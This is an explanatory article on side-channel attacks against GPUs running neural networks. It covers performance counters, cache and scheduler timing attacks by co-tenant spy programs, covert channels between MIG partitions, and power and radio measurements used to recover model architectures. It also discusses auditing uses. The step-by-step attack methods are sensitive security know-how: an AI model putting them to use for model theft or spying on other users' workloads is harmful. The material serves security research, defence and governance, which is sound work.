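# Side-channel attacks on GPUs that run machine learning, and performance counters as evidence of what was computed

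## What does a GPU give away while it runs a neural network?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs now do much of the arithmetic in neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that training adjusts. The time a GPU takes, the power it draws, the weak radio waves it emits and the values of the counters its manufacturer built in for engineers all vary with the calculation. In a side-channel attack, an outsider uses these traces to learn something about a network, or about the people who use it, without seeing the network's files. An auditor could, in principle, use the power draw or the counters to find out whether a company trained a model it had promised not to train.

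### The parts of the chip

*How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a chip such as NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to a stick of fast memory. The cores are called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100 has 132 of them, and its successor, the B200, has 148.

According to NVIDIA's launch figures (2022), each SM in an H100 has four tensor cores, which multiply small matrices and add up the results, and 256 KB of its own fast memory. It also has 128 general-purpose arithmetic units, called CUDA cores. These do the remaining work, which *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) lists as activation functions, element-by-element operations and sums.

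All the SMs share a 50 MB L2 cache, a small, fast store for recently used data from the GPU's 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This memory reaches 3.35 TB/s in the shipping part (NVIDIA's announcement gave a preliminary 3 TB/s). NVLink carries up to 900 GB/s between a GPU and its neighbours, and a slower PCIe link (128 GB/s) connects the GPU to the host, the ordinary computer that gives it work. Two programs on one GPU can compete for the same cache and memory, and each can then detect the delays that the other causes.

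### From layers to kernels

The host sends a neural network to the GPU as a series of kernels. A kernel is one program launched on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication (GEMM). Each kernel is a grid of thread blocks, which the hardware distributes among the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs).

A network's layers determine which kernels run and how large they are. Large language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of identically shaped layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by D numbers, and each layer turns those into D new ones. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts seven large matrices in a standard layer. Four are for attention, the part in which a token draws on other tokens, and each is usually D × D. The other three are for the feed-forward part and have size D × F, where F is a larger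 inner width. A layer therefore has about 4D² + 3DF weights.

Take D = 4,096, F = 11,008 and 32 layers. That gives 202 million weights per layer and 6.5 billion in the stack, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens adds another quarter of a billion: what the industry would sell as a 7-billion-parameter model. One pass through it consists of the same seven multiplications, with some smaller kernels in between, 32 times over. (Software often merges a few of these kernels. The repetition survives.)

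Multiplying an n × k matrix by a k × m matrix takes 2nkm operations, one multiplication and one addition for each combination of indices. For a text of 2,000 tokens, a kernel that multiplies by a D × D matrix needs about 67 billion operations, and one that multiplies by a D × F matrix needs about 180 billion. If both run at the same efficiency, the second takes F/D, or 2.7, times as long as the first. So anyone who can see where kernels begin and end can count how many times the pattern of kernels repeats to get the number of layers, and compare durations to get the proportions of the matrices.

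Real timings are less smooth than this because a typical GEMM kernel cuts its output into tiles, say 128 × 256 numbers each, and gives one tile to each thread block. The D × F kernel above then has 16 × 43 = 688 tiles. If each of 132 SMs takes one tile at a time, the kernel needs five full rounds and a sixth that is mostly empty. A slightly different F could leave the number of rounds, and so the duration, unchanged. Timing therefore tends to narrow a size to a range, and an attacker needs other constraints to narrow it further.

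Those constraints can be strong. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes an attack that recovered matrix sizes from cache activity on a CPU and used them to work out the layers of image-recognition networks. For example, a filter matrix of 64 × 576 in a layer with 64 input channels implies filters of 3 × 3 pixels, because 576/64 = 9. With rules like this, the attackers cut the possible structures of VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16, and those of ResNet-50 from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. The step from matrix sizes to layers also applies to GPUs, but these numbers do not, because the cache and software are different.

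### Training and inference

Training repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. The backward pass then computes how the prediction error would change with each weight. Finally, the optimiser update changes the weights.

The forward pass costs 2 operations per weight per token, since every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs 4. To see why, write one layer's multiplication as C = AB, where A holds the layer's inputs, B its weights, and L is the error. Training needs two derivatives:

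- ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), which says how to change the weights
- ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which the layer below needs for its own calculation

Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the original. The total is 6 operations per weight per token. The research group EleutherAI writes this as C ≈ 6PD, where C is total compute, P is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the dataset, not the width. Papers from OpenAI and DeepMind proposed this rule and checked it by experiment.

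The optimiser update looks quite different on the hardware because it happens once per batch, does very little arithmetic, and reads and rewrites the whole state of the model. A common training setup keeps about 16 bytes per weight: the weight in two precisions, its gradient, and two running averages. For 7 billion parameters this comes to 112 GB, more than one H100 can hold. Several GPUs then split the job and exchange gradients, typically in bursts over NVLink that recur with every training cycle.

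Training also has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. How To Scale Your Model estimates that saving all of them would take roughly 84 TB for a 64-layer model of width 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens. In practice, engineers discard some of these results and recompute them later, which can raise the amount of computation from 6 operations per weight towards 8.

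Inference, the use of a finished model, has two phases, prefill and decode, with no backward pass or optimiser update. During prefill the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. During decode it generates the answer one token at a time, running through all the layers again for each new token.

### A model with 7 billion parameters

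The rules above give most of what one needs to predict the traces of such a model. It takes about 14 billion operations per token in a forward pass and about 42 billion in training. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the weights fill 14 GB. That is 280 times the size of the H100's L2 cache, so next to nothing survives there from one decode step to the next, and each step has to fetch the weights from HBM again. At 3.35 TB/s this takes

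14 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 4.2 ms.

The arithmetic for one token takes little time by comparison. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 14 billion operations take 0.014 ms. Decoding for a single user keeps the tensor cores busy about 0.3% of the time, and memory speed limits it to at most 240 tokens a second.

Prefill, by contrast, is limited by the speed of the tensor cores. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 28 trillion operations, which take 28 ms at full speed, while the weights still have to be read only once. Serving many users together moves decode toward the same limit, because one reading of the weights can serve them all. At around 300 simultaneous users, the arithmetic takes 4.2 ms, as long as reading the weights.

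The length of the conversation shows up too. With the dimensions above and 16-bit numbers, the KV cache takes about half a megabyte per token, and each decode step reads all of it. After 2,000 tokens this adds 0.3 ms to the step. After 20,000 tokens it adds 3.1 ms, and the model has slowed from 4.2 to 7.3 ms per token. (Many models store fewer keys and values, which shrinks the effect.)

Power follows from the same bookkeeping. Most of the variable part of a chip's power goes into switching transistors, roughly

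P ≈ αCV²f,

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuits that switch in each cycle. Prefill and training keep the tensor cores switching and push the H100 towards its limit of 700 watts. Single-user decode leaves them almost idle while the memory works flat out. A power trace (a recording of the power draw over time) can thus show where the prompt ended and the answer began. The data matters a little as well, since a wire that carries the same bit twice in a row does not switch. And currents that change produce electromagnetic fields, which is where the radio emissions come from.

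All these times are lower bounds, and real software runs slower by varying amounts. Different models can also leave the same trace, a problem that better measurement does not remove. A step of 4.2 ms fits both 7 billion weights at 16 bits and 14 billion weights at 8 bits. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, typically two, so the operations per token reflect the active weights and are weak evidence of the total. The count of 2 operations per weight also leaves out the comparison of tokens with each other inside attention. According to the formula in How To Scale Your Model, a model of width 4,096 needs as many operations for these comparisons as for everything else at around 33,000 tokens.

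### What counts as a side channel

A side channel is information that leaks through a physical or timing effect of a computation rather than through its intended output. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that carefully timing private-key operations could reveal secret keys. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, 1998) announced attacks that find keys from the power consumption of a device such as a smartcard, which correlates with the operations the device performs.

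Neural networks are an unusual target compared with cryptographic keys. A key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a network may have billions of weights, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that how much these leak can vary greatly from layer to layer. An attacker who gets a network's layers roughly right may already have something worth selling, whereas a key is useless if even one bit is wrong.

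Three other kinds of attack on the same hardware often appear under the same heading:

- **Tapping a bus.** An attacker who puts a probe on the link between GPU and host reads the data itself. Encryption stops this.
- **Reading leftover memory.** If a GPU does not clear its memory between two customers, the second can read what the first left behind. This is a failure of isolation, and wiping the memory cures it.
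- **Rowhammer.** Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker changes the data and need not learn anything from it.

It isn't always clear what counts as a side channel. Mohammadi and colleagues review an attack on a chip that encrypted everything it kept in memory. The attackers could still see which addresses the chip wrote and read. They could tell where each layer ended because one layer writes its results to a block of memory and the next layer reads that block straight away. This is a side channel, even though it involved watching a memory bus, because the access pattern leaked while the contents stayed secret. The survey also counts deliberate faults as "active" side-channel attacks. A narrower definition that excludes them keeps observation separate from tampering, which is useful because an auditor only observes.

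### What the GPU measures about itself

The GPU itself records some of the relevant signals, so reading them doesn't require an antenna. A performance counter is a hardware register that counts low-level events on the chip, such as instructions executed or bytes read from memory. Telemetry is coarser and consists of regular readings of the GPU's general state. On NVIDIA hardware, the host reads telemetry through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which the command-line tool nvidia-smi also uses. The values below are typical but vary with the GPU and its driver.

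| Level | Typical contents | Sampling rate | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-kernel counters, through a profiler such as Nsight Compute | Instructions by type, tensor-core activity, bytes to and from HBM, cache hits, duration | One set of values per kernel | Usually an administrator, or users with an administrator's permission |
| Fleet-level counters, through NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager | Share of time that SMs, tensor cores and HBM are active; bytes over NVLink and PCIe | About once a second, at most about ten times | The operator's monitoring system |
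| NVML telemetry | Power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory in use | From about one to some tens of fresh readings a second | By default, any account on the host |

The first row and the other two differ greatly in detail. In one second the example model can take 240 decode steps with 224 large matrix multiplications each, so a reading once a second averages over more than 50,000 of them. The averaging removes the layer-by-layer pattern but preserves the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic, plus any slow rhythm such as the cycle of training.

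Per-kernel counters keep the pattern, but collecting them slows the program down. The chip has fewer physical counters than there are events to count, so a profiler may run the same kernel several times to count them all.

NVML's utilisation figure has a misleading name. It gives the share of time during which at least one kernel was running, so a kernel that occupies only one of 132 SMs can bring it to 100%. The fleet-level figure for tensor-core activity is much closer to what most people mean by how hard a GPU is working.

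Operators can also split an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts and rent them to different customers. According to NVIDIA, each part has its own set of performance monitors, so a customer could in principle profile their own part without seeing events from the others.

### Who is in a position to look

An attacker can only use traces they can reach, so claims about GPU side channels mean little unless they state what access the attacker had. Four kinds of access cover most cases.

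A *remote user* has only a network connection. They can send prompts to a model and measure how long the first token takes (mostly prefill) and how quickly the rest follow (decode). Someone who intercepts another customer's encrypted connection can see the timing and size of the packets but not their text.

A *co-tenant* runs a program on the same GPU or server as the victim. Cloud companies rent out shared machines, so an attacker may only need to rent capacity and happen to be placed on the victim's machine. The co-tenant mainly relies on its own program, which uses the shared cache or memory and times each access, and infers from the delays what the victim is doing. When the GPU alternates between two customers' programs, the switches can also leak timing information.

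The *privileged operator* runs the machine, controls its software, including the driver, and can read all three levels of counters. An operator rarely needs a side channel, since it can usually copy the model out of memory. The exception is confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's workload secret from the operator through hardware isolation and encryption. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU to support it. The operator's privileges are also a problem in an audit, because the party under suspicion controls the software that reports the counters.

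The last observer is the *person near the machine*, who puts a current sensor on a power cable or an antenna close to the chip. This person needs no account, and laboratory instruments can take millions of samples a second, compared with tens from NVML. The most exposed devices, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, are cameras, drones and others that an attacker can take home. Data centres are harder to attack this way because they have guards and locked doors, and any measurement from a distance mixes signals from many GPUs. An auditor with permission to enter could still put a meter on the power feed, and the operator's software could not control what the meter records.

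## What can a program that shares the GPU learn about a model?

A program on an NVIDIA GPU can read performance counters only for its own kernels. These counters can still reveal other programs' activity, because programs on the same chip compete for its caches, memory and arithmetic units. Suppose an attacker's program keeps some data in the L2 cache. If another program's kernel evicts that data, the attacker's next reads of it miss the cache, and the attacker's own count of cache misses goes up.

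In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) used this effect to learn something about a neural network in another program. They believed theirs were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs.

### A spy that reads its own counters

The attacker in this work has an ordinary user account and runs a spy program on the victim's GPU. In 2018 such a program had three sources of information. It could check how much of the GPU's memory was free as often as every 60 microseconds, and so record when the victim allocated memory and how much. It could also read its own performance counters, and it could time its own operations, which take longer while the victim is using the same parts of the chip.

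For the neural network, the researchers used the counters. Their victim was a small training program from Rodinia, a public collection of GPU benchmarks. The attack has five steps:

1. The spy and the victim run at the same time. Programs on an NVIDIA GPU normally take turns, but NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from different programs run together if there is room for both.
2. The spy puts at least one thread block on every SM. Some of its threads do arithmetic, others read from various parts of the cache, and others read from the GPU's main memory. Whatever the victim does, it gets in the way of some of them.
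3. The spy launches several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to cover the victim's whole run, and reads its counters after each one.
4. The attacker boils the readings of each counter down to a few statistics: minimum, maximum, average, slope, spread, and two measures of the shape of the distribution.
5. A classifier, which the attacker has trained on recordings of networks of known size, matches the new recording to a size.

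The researchers varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and made ten recordings at each size. The best of their three classifiers looked up the three most similar recordings. Its average precision was 88.6% (when it named a size, it was usually right), and its average recall was 86.3% (it found most of the recordings of each size). The most useful counters included those for memory traffic and cache misses, which is plausible because a wider input layer has a larger weight matrix to read and update.

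The paper's abstract describes this as deriving the "internal parameters" of a network, which overstates the result. The attacker learned one number, the width of the input layer, about a program they already knew and had recorded many times. They did not learn how many layers the network had, or any of its weights. The paper also gives the range of sizes tested but not the spacing between them, which matters because it's much easier to tell 1,024 neurons from 2,048 than from 1,100. All the published figures come from one desktop card, a GeForce GTX 745, though the team confirmed that the same leaks existed on two other NVIDIA GPUs.

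Readings of free memory worked well against a different kind of victim. When a web browser drew a page with the GPU, the pattern of allocations identified the site with about 90% precision among 200 popular ones. The researchers didn't try this on a neural network, but the arithmetic suggests that it would give something away. Loading the 7-billion-parameter model of the previous section at 16 bits per weight makes free memory drop by about 14 GB, which narrows down the size of the model at once. (Much of the software that serves language models reserves most of the free memory when it starts, whatever the size of the model. That hides the total, for reasons that have nothing to do with security.)

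### From one layer to a whole architecture

*Leaky DNN*, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, presents an attack that tries to recover the sequence of layers in a model. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attack in their survey. The attacker again rents time on the victim's GPU and can run any kernels on it, but has no access to the victim's code. This time the two programs take turns. Each time the GPU switches between them, it has to save one program's state and load the other's, and the resulting delays vary with what the victim was doing.

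A layer may finish after very few switches, giving the attacker too few readings. The attacker therefore runs several light spy kernels at once to slow the victim down, so that each layer spans more switches and yields more readings. The spy collects these readings through CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for profilers.

The attacker analyzes the trace with LSTMs, a type of neural network suited to sequences. One set of LSTMs labels each stretch of the trace with a layer type, such as convolutional or fully connected. Others estimate each layer's number of neurons or filters, filter size and stride (how far the filter moves at each step). The attacker then corrects the result with rules of thumb about network design, for instance that convolutional layers usually come before pooling layers. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the attack reconstructed two image-recognition networks, ZFNet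 and VGG-16, with high precision, but they give no figure.

Labelling layers one by one, rather than matching a whole recording to a known network, could in principle reveal an architecture that the attacker has never seen, as long as its layers are familiar. The last step partly undoes this advantage, because rules that correct a misread layer would also change an unusual design into a common one. ZFNet and VGG-16 are both conventional, so success on them doesn't show how well the attack works on a design that breaks the rules.

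The EZClone attack in *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (O'Brien Weiss, 2023) needs much less data. It uses an aggregate profile, which contains totals for a whole run, such as how long the GPU spent on each kind of operation, but not the order of events. With these totals, O'Brien Weiss identified the architectures in the vision collection of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, with 100% accuracy. The collection contains standard designs that anyone can download.

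*InferNet* (2023), a paper on the same attack, explains how the attacker prepares on their own machines. They record 20 profiles for each combination of 90 candidate architectures and two kinds of GPU, for a total of 3,600 profiles covering 36,000 inference runs. They then clean the data and train a classifier that maps a profile to an architecture. To carry out the attack, they get a profile of the victim's model and use the classifier to find which candidate fits.

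Totals are enough for this attack, even without patterns in time, because picking one of 90 candidates takes only about 6.5 bits of information (log₂ 90), and a profile contains many numbers, several of which differ between any two designs. For example, a network with 101 layers launches more kernels than one with 50, regardless of their order. Scrambling only the order of operations would therefore do little to stop the attack. Adding dummy computation, which changes the totals, reduced the attack's success in O'Brien Weiss's tests.

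EZClone's weakness is that it can only choose from a fixed list of designs. If the victim runs a private design, a classifier of this kind will still return one from the list. The result may be close enough to be useful or quite wrong, and we can't tell which from 100% accuracy on listed designs.

EZClone needs less data than the 2018 attack by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, but more access. The spy program in the 2018 attack read counters for its own kernels, while EZClone uses a profile of the victim's kernels, so the attacker needs permission to profile somebody else's program.

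### What NVIDIA closed, and what it left open

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication and understood that the company would let administrators turn off counter access for ordinary users. NVIDIA went further and turned it off by default. Since early 2019, its drivers have refused counter access to anyone who isn't an administrator, so an ordinary user who starts a profiler gets a permission error. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6260 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

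With this setting in place, the 2018 attack on the neural network fails at step 3. EZClone also fails unless the attacker has administrator rights, and *Leaky DNN* fails to the extent that it relies on counters. All three could still work on a machine with an old driver, or one whose administrator has lifted the restriction. An administrator might lift it because developers need the counters to make their programs faster. On a cluster shared by machine-learning researchers, the administrator has to choose between giving them easy access to the counters and closing the leak.

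Renting a virtual machine does not usually get around the restriction. A virtual machine that shares a GPU normally cannot read counters unless the host's administrator has enabled profiling for it. One that has a whole GPU may be able to read them, but then no other customer's programs are running on that GPU to spy on.

The restriction covers only counters. Any program can still check how much GPU memory is free, and by default any account on the host can read NVML telemetry. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had instead proposed making such readings less frequent or less exact, and they tested this on the browser attack with 50 websites. Limiting the spy to two queries a second still left it with about 40% precision. Rounding the readings to steps of 8 MB cut precision to about 7%, and combining 4 MB steps with rarer queries cut it to almost 4%, compared with 2% for guessing.

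These settings suit web pages, whose allocations in the tests started at 128 KB, but they would do little to protect a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter example, one of the larger weight matrices occupies 90 MB and the whole model 14 GB, so a reading rounded to a multiple of 8 MB still gives the total to within a tenth of a percent.

### Leaks that need no counters

Without counters, a spy can still time its own operations. What it can time depends on how the two programs share the GPU.

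| Way of sharing | When the programs run | What a spy can time |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing (the default) | In turn | How long the victim's turns last |
| MPS | Together, on the same SMs | Delays in the caches, memory and arithmetic units |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Together, on separate parts of the chip | Delays on whatever the parts still share, such as the link to the host |

The classic method for a cache is *prime and probe*. A cache consists of many small sets, and each memory address belongs to one of them. The spy fills a set with its own data (the "prime"), waits, and then reads the data again (the "probe"). A fast read means the data is still there, while a slow one means the victim has used an address in the same set and pushed the spy's data out. The spy repeats this for many sets to learn which parts of the cache the victim used and when.

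Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered attacks of this kind "virtually impossible" on GPUs because thousands of threads run at once and share small caches, so a spy can't tell which of the victim's operations caused a particular miss. They were right about individual misses, but an attacker who wants a model's architecture doesn't need to trace them, because the overall pattern of busy and quiet cache sets can be enough to recognise a program.

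*Spy in the GPU-box*, by Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023), obtained such patterns with a spy program running on a different GPU from the victim's. According to SC Magazine's *Novel multi-GPU targeted side-channel attacks examined*, the researchers worked out how caching operates in NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with several Pascal-generation GPUs. A program on one GPU can read memory that belongs to another, and these reads pass through the second GPU's cache, so the spy can prime and probe that cache from its own GPU. The researchers recorded the victim's memory accesses over time in what they call a memorygram, and used it to recognise the application the victim was running. Mohammadi and colleagues add that the leaked data included information about a model on the remote GPU.

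So having a GPU to oneself is not always enough. But the spy must be able to keep data in the memory of the victim's GPU, and a provider can prevent this by giving each customer exclusive use of a GPU and its memory. Pascal dates from 2016, and its cache is much smaller than the H100's 50 MB.

A large model may also obscure this signal. During decode, the 7-billion-parameter model reads its weights from memory at up to 3.35 TB/s, enough to fill the H100's L2 cache about every 15 microseconds. A spy that probes less often than that would find nearly all its data evicted from the cache, and would learn that something large was running but not which layer. Small networks whose weights fit in the cache would leave a more detailed pattern. This estimate is based on bandwidth alone, and real caches don't always discard the oldest data first.

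The same trick works on other shared parts of the GPU. Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones, and it keeps recent translations in a small buffer. A spy can fill this buffer by accessing many separate regions of memory, wait, and then time the same accesses again. Slow accesses mean that the victim has pushed translations out. Each entry covers a whole region of memory, so this gives a coarser picture than the data cache does, but a large model uses many regions.

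A program can also learn about a model from traffic on the PCIe bus between the host and the GPU. *LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang) shows that programs can measure contention on this bus, and describes the vulnerability as present in all systems with modern GPUs. A spy program keeps sending small transfers across the bus and detects when other programs' transfers delay them. What it can learn about a neural network depends on what data crosses the bus. Loading 14 GB of weights occupies the link for at least a tenth of a second. Once the weights are on the GPU, decode transfers little more than the tokens, so a spy would struggle to make out layers. Training on images produces more traffic, because each new batch has to come from the host.

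NVLink carries the bursts of gradients that GPUs exchange in every training step. A spy program that can time its own transfers on the same links could in principle detect the pattern of these bursts and infer how long a step takes.

### Timing the turns

In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a leak in the scheduler, the part of the GPU that selects which program runs next. Their attack works from an ordinary account, with the GPU's default sharing mode and all security patches installed. It doesn't require the spy and the victim to compete for any particular cache or arithmetic unit.

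The researchers first had to find out how long a turn can last, since NVIDIA hadn't fully disclosed this. They wrote a kernel that only counts through an empty loop, and ran it next to another program that was multiplying matrices. Loops shorter than about 2 ms took as long as they did on an idle GPU, but a 2.1 ms loop took about 2 ms longer. The GPU had paused it when its turn ended, given the other program a turn, and then let it finish. The maximum turn length was the same on all three GPUs they tested.

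For the attack on an RTX 3080, they set the loop to 2.5 ms. That's longer than one turn and shorter than two, so the spy runs for about 2.1 ms, the victim gets exactly one turn, and the spy runs for its remaining 0.4 ms. (Hence the name.) The measured time is then

T ≈ 2.5 ms + v + 0.2 ms,

where v is the length of the victim's turn and 0.2 ms is overhead. If the spy measures 3.2 ms, the victim's turn lasted 0.5 ms. The spy repeats this thousands of times and ends up with a list of the victim's turns in order.

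The lists differ between networks. While a ResNet was training, most measurements fell between 4.5 and 5.0 ms, about what the formula gives when the victim uses its full turn (2.5 + 2.1 + 0.2 = 4.8 ms). VGG-13 had longer stretches of measurements around 4.5 ms than VGG-11, which has two fewer layers. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, to VGG-13 produced additional measurements between 3 and 4 ms, which correspond to the victim's turns lasting roughly 0.3 to 1.3 ms.

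Kim and colleagues recorded 20 image-recognition models from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families during training and taught an LSTM to tell them apart. They tested it on new recordings, each covering one training epoch (a single pass through the training data, here 4,000 images). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same images the attacker had used to prepare, and 94.0% when the images were different. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The small gap between the two scores is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to recognise the models rather than the images.

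Other programs on the GPU make the attack less reliable. The F1 score fell to 85.9% with a fixed number of background programs, and to as low as 50.2% when their number varied a lot. A busy shared server is probably closer to the second case. But training repeats the same steps for hours or days, so an attacker who is right half the time can take many recordings and choose the most common answer, as long as the mistakes don't all point to the same wrong model.

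As with EZClone, the attacker learns only which model on a list the victim is running, which is less than the paper's phrase "neural network recovery" might suggest. All three test GPUs (an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090) are consumer cards, and the spy has to run as a native program on the same machine. Kim and colleagues present the scheduler as a newly discovered source of leaks and don't claim that their attack is stronger than earlier ones.

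Language models would be harder to spy on this way. A full turn of 2.1 ms fits about half of the 224 large matrix multiplications in one decode step of the 7-billion-parameter model. If the software queues its kernels in advance, as serving software generally does, the victim will use all of every turn and the spy will keep measuring 4.8 ms. Its measurements would show when the model was busy or waiting for work, but almost nothing about the layers.

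MPS stops this attack between two CUDA programs (programs written with NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs), because they no longer take turns. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the jumps in timing disappeared when their loop and the matrix multiplication both ran under MPS. The jumps remained when the other program was drawing graphics, which MPS doesn't handle. But MPS also allowed the spy and the victim to run at the same time in the 2018 attack. An administrator who turns it on to hide the length of the turns lets the spy share the victim's caches and memory bandwidth while the victim is using them.

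### What partitioning isolates

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), the feature that splits one GPU into separate parts, avoids this trade-off for most of the chip. Each part has its own SMs, its own share of the L2 cache and its own paths to its own section of memory. A spy in one part can fill its share of the cache without displacing the victim's data. The two programs also run at the same time on separate SMs, so they don't take turns. MIG should therefore stop the attacks above that rely on contention in the SMs or the L2 cache, as well as *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, provided that no two customers share a part.

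MIG does not isolate the PCIe link to the host, which all the parts share. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues examined the components of GPUs outside the cores and built a covert channel over PCIe between two MIG parts. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate: one sends a message by using the shared component in a pattern, and the other reads it by timing its own transfers. This proves that a signal can get from one part to the other, but not that a spy could identify a model, since a neural network's transfers aren't designed to be easy to read.

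A covert channel still gives a rough upper limit on a leak. Naghibijouybari and colleagues measured one that used readings of free memory. The sender allocated memory to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0. The channel carried about 4,000 bits a second without restrictions, 98 when the receiver was limited to 100 queries a second, and 2 when it was limited to two. Even at the slowest rate, a deliberate sender could identify one of 90 known architectures in a few seconds. A victim program would leak information much less efficiently, but it may run the same model for weeks.

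Miao and colleagues also built channels between programs running under MPS, using NVML readings that require no special permission. These readings are coarse, but they reflect everything running on the chip.

Whether MIG prevents spying through address translation is harder to judge, because the GPU has several levels of translation buffer and MIG protects only the levels where each partition has its own buffer. The partitions also share a power supply, and a sensor on the supply measures their combined draw.

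## What do power draw and radio emissions reveal about a model's structure?

An attacker can measure a GPU's power draw with a sensor on its power cable, without running a program on the GPU or having an account on the host, so NVIDIA's restrictions on performance counters don't affect this method. An antenna can pick up the GPU's radio emissions from the next room. Either method records a single signal that combines everything the GPU is doing, and the attacker has to infer the model's layers from it.

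### From switching to current to a magnetic field

Each time a wire inside the chip switches from 0 to 1, it draws a tiny charge from the power supply. A matrix multiplication keeps a large part of the chip switching, so the charges add up to a large current. Between kernels, most of the chip is idle, and the current drops.

Power typically reaches the card at 12 volts, so a GPU that draws 240 watts through its cable needs 20 amperes. A current I in a long straight wire produces a magnetic field

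B = μ₀I / 2πr

at distance r, where μ₀ is a physical constant. For 20 amperes at 5 mm this gives 0.8 millitesla, about 16 times the Earth's field. The cable also contains return wires, whose current flows the other way and cancels part of the field. What remains falls off roughly with the square of the distance, so at half a metre it is some 10,000 times weaker than at 5 mm. A magnetic sensor therefore has to sit right next to the cable. (An auditor can measure the same current with permission: *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) considers a verifier's own probe on the power supply of a GPU.)

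Radio waves travel further. Memory clocks, memory refresh circuits and voltage regulators all oscillate for as long as the card is on, and the metal tracks on a circuit board act as small antennas, as *SpyDir* (2026) explains for hidden cameras. A steady oscillation carries no information about the workload. But when the GPU reads or writes memory, the strength of the wave changes, much as music changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in 2026, write this as a product:

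received signal(t) = carrier(t) × workload(t).

A receiver that follows the strength of the wave gets the workload back.

Manufacturers deliberately vary clock frequencies a little to spread this energy over a wider band, but the signal remains detectable. Xiao and colleagues picked up the same inference run anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz, even though the memory clocks of their GPUs run above 6 GHz. Their formula doesn't explain this well, since it puts most of the energy close to the clock frequency. Some other component may be the source, though this matters little to an attacker who learns from recordings.

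A GPU raises its voltage and clock frequency under load, which changes its emissions and leaks coarser information. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) lists this effect alongside the fixed-frequency signals. Recognising a broad type of workload is easier than recovering layers. The survey cites a system that detected cryptocurrency mining on 14 GPU models with over 98% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 0.7%.

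### A three-dollar sensor on the cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues recorded the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021; published at USENIX Security 2022). Their sensor costs $3, takes 47,000 readings a second and sits within millimetres of the cable, and a separate converter card digitises its output. One situation they consider is a vendor installing its model on a customer's premises, where the customer can query the model but can't open the software.

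The attacker sends one query, which can have any content because the signal depends on the kind and size of each operation and hardly at all on the values being processed. The query has to be big enough to keep the GPU busy, around 64 to 96 images at once for a typical image-recognition network, because a single image produces too weak a signal. To work out the layer sizes, the attacker also has to know the image size and the number of images.

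Before the attack, Maia and colleagues ran 500 networks on their own GPUs while a profiler recorded when each operation ran. The sensor and the profiler use different clocks, so the team began each recording with a short burst of heavy arithmetic and used the resulting spike in the signal to line up the two records.

An LSTM trained on these recordings splits a new trace into operations. The signal drops sharply between kernels, and the LSTM, which processes the trace forwards and backwards, labels each sample as a convolution, an activation function and so on. Fixed rules then clean up the labels, for instance by merging neighbouring stretches with the same label.

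The attack next uses a separate small network to estimate each of a layer's settings, such as its input and output size, filter width, stride, and padding (the blank border that it adds to an image). Each network receives the duration of the layer's segment of the signal and the average signal level in equal slices of that segment. It also receives the same measurements for the following operation, whose workload tends to be proportional to the layer's output.

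Because the estimates are independent, they may not fit together. In a convolutional layer, the sizes have to satisfy

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter − 1) − 1) / stride⌋ + 1,

where dilation is the spacing between the pixels that a filter reads, usually 1. The researchers therefore solve an integer program. It looks for the whole numbers xᵢ that minimise Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)², where the xᵢ* are the first estimates, subject to this formula and a few other conditions. Each layer's output must match the next layer's input, a convolution's output can't be larger than its input, and filter widths must be odd. Stride and dilation keep their estimated values, which makes the problem easy to solve even with more than 1,000 unknowns.

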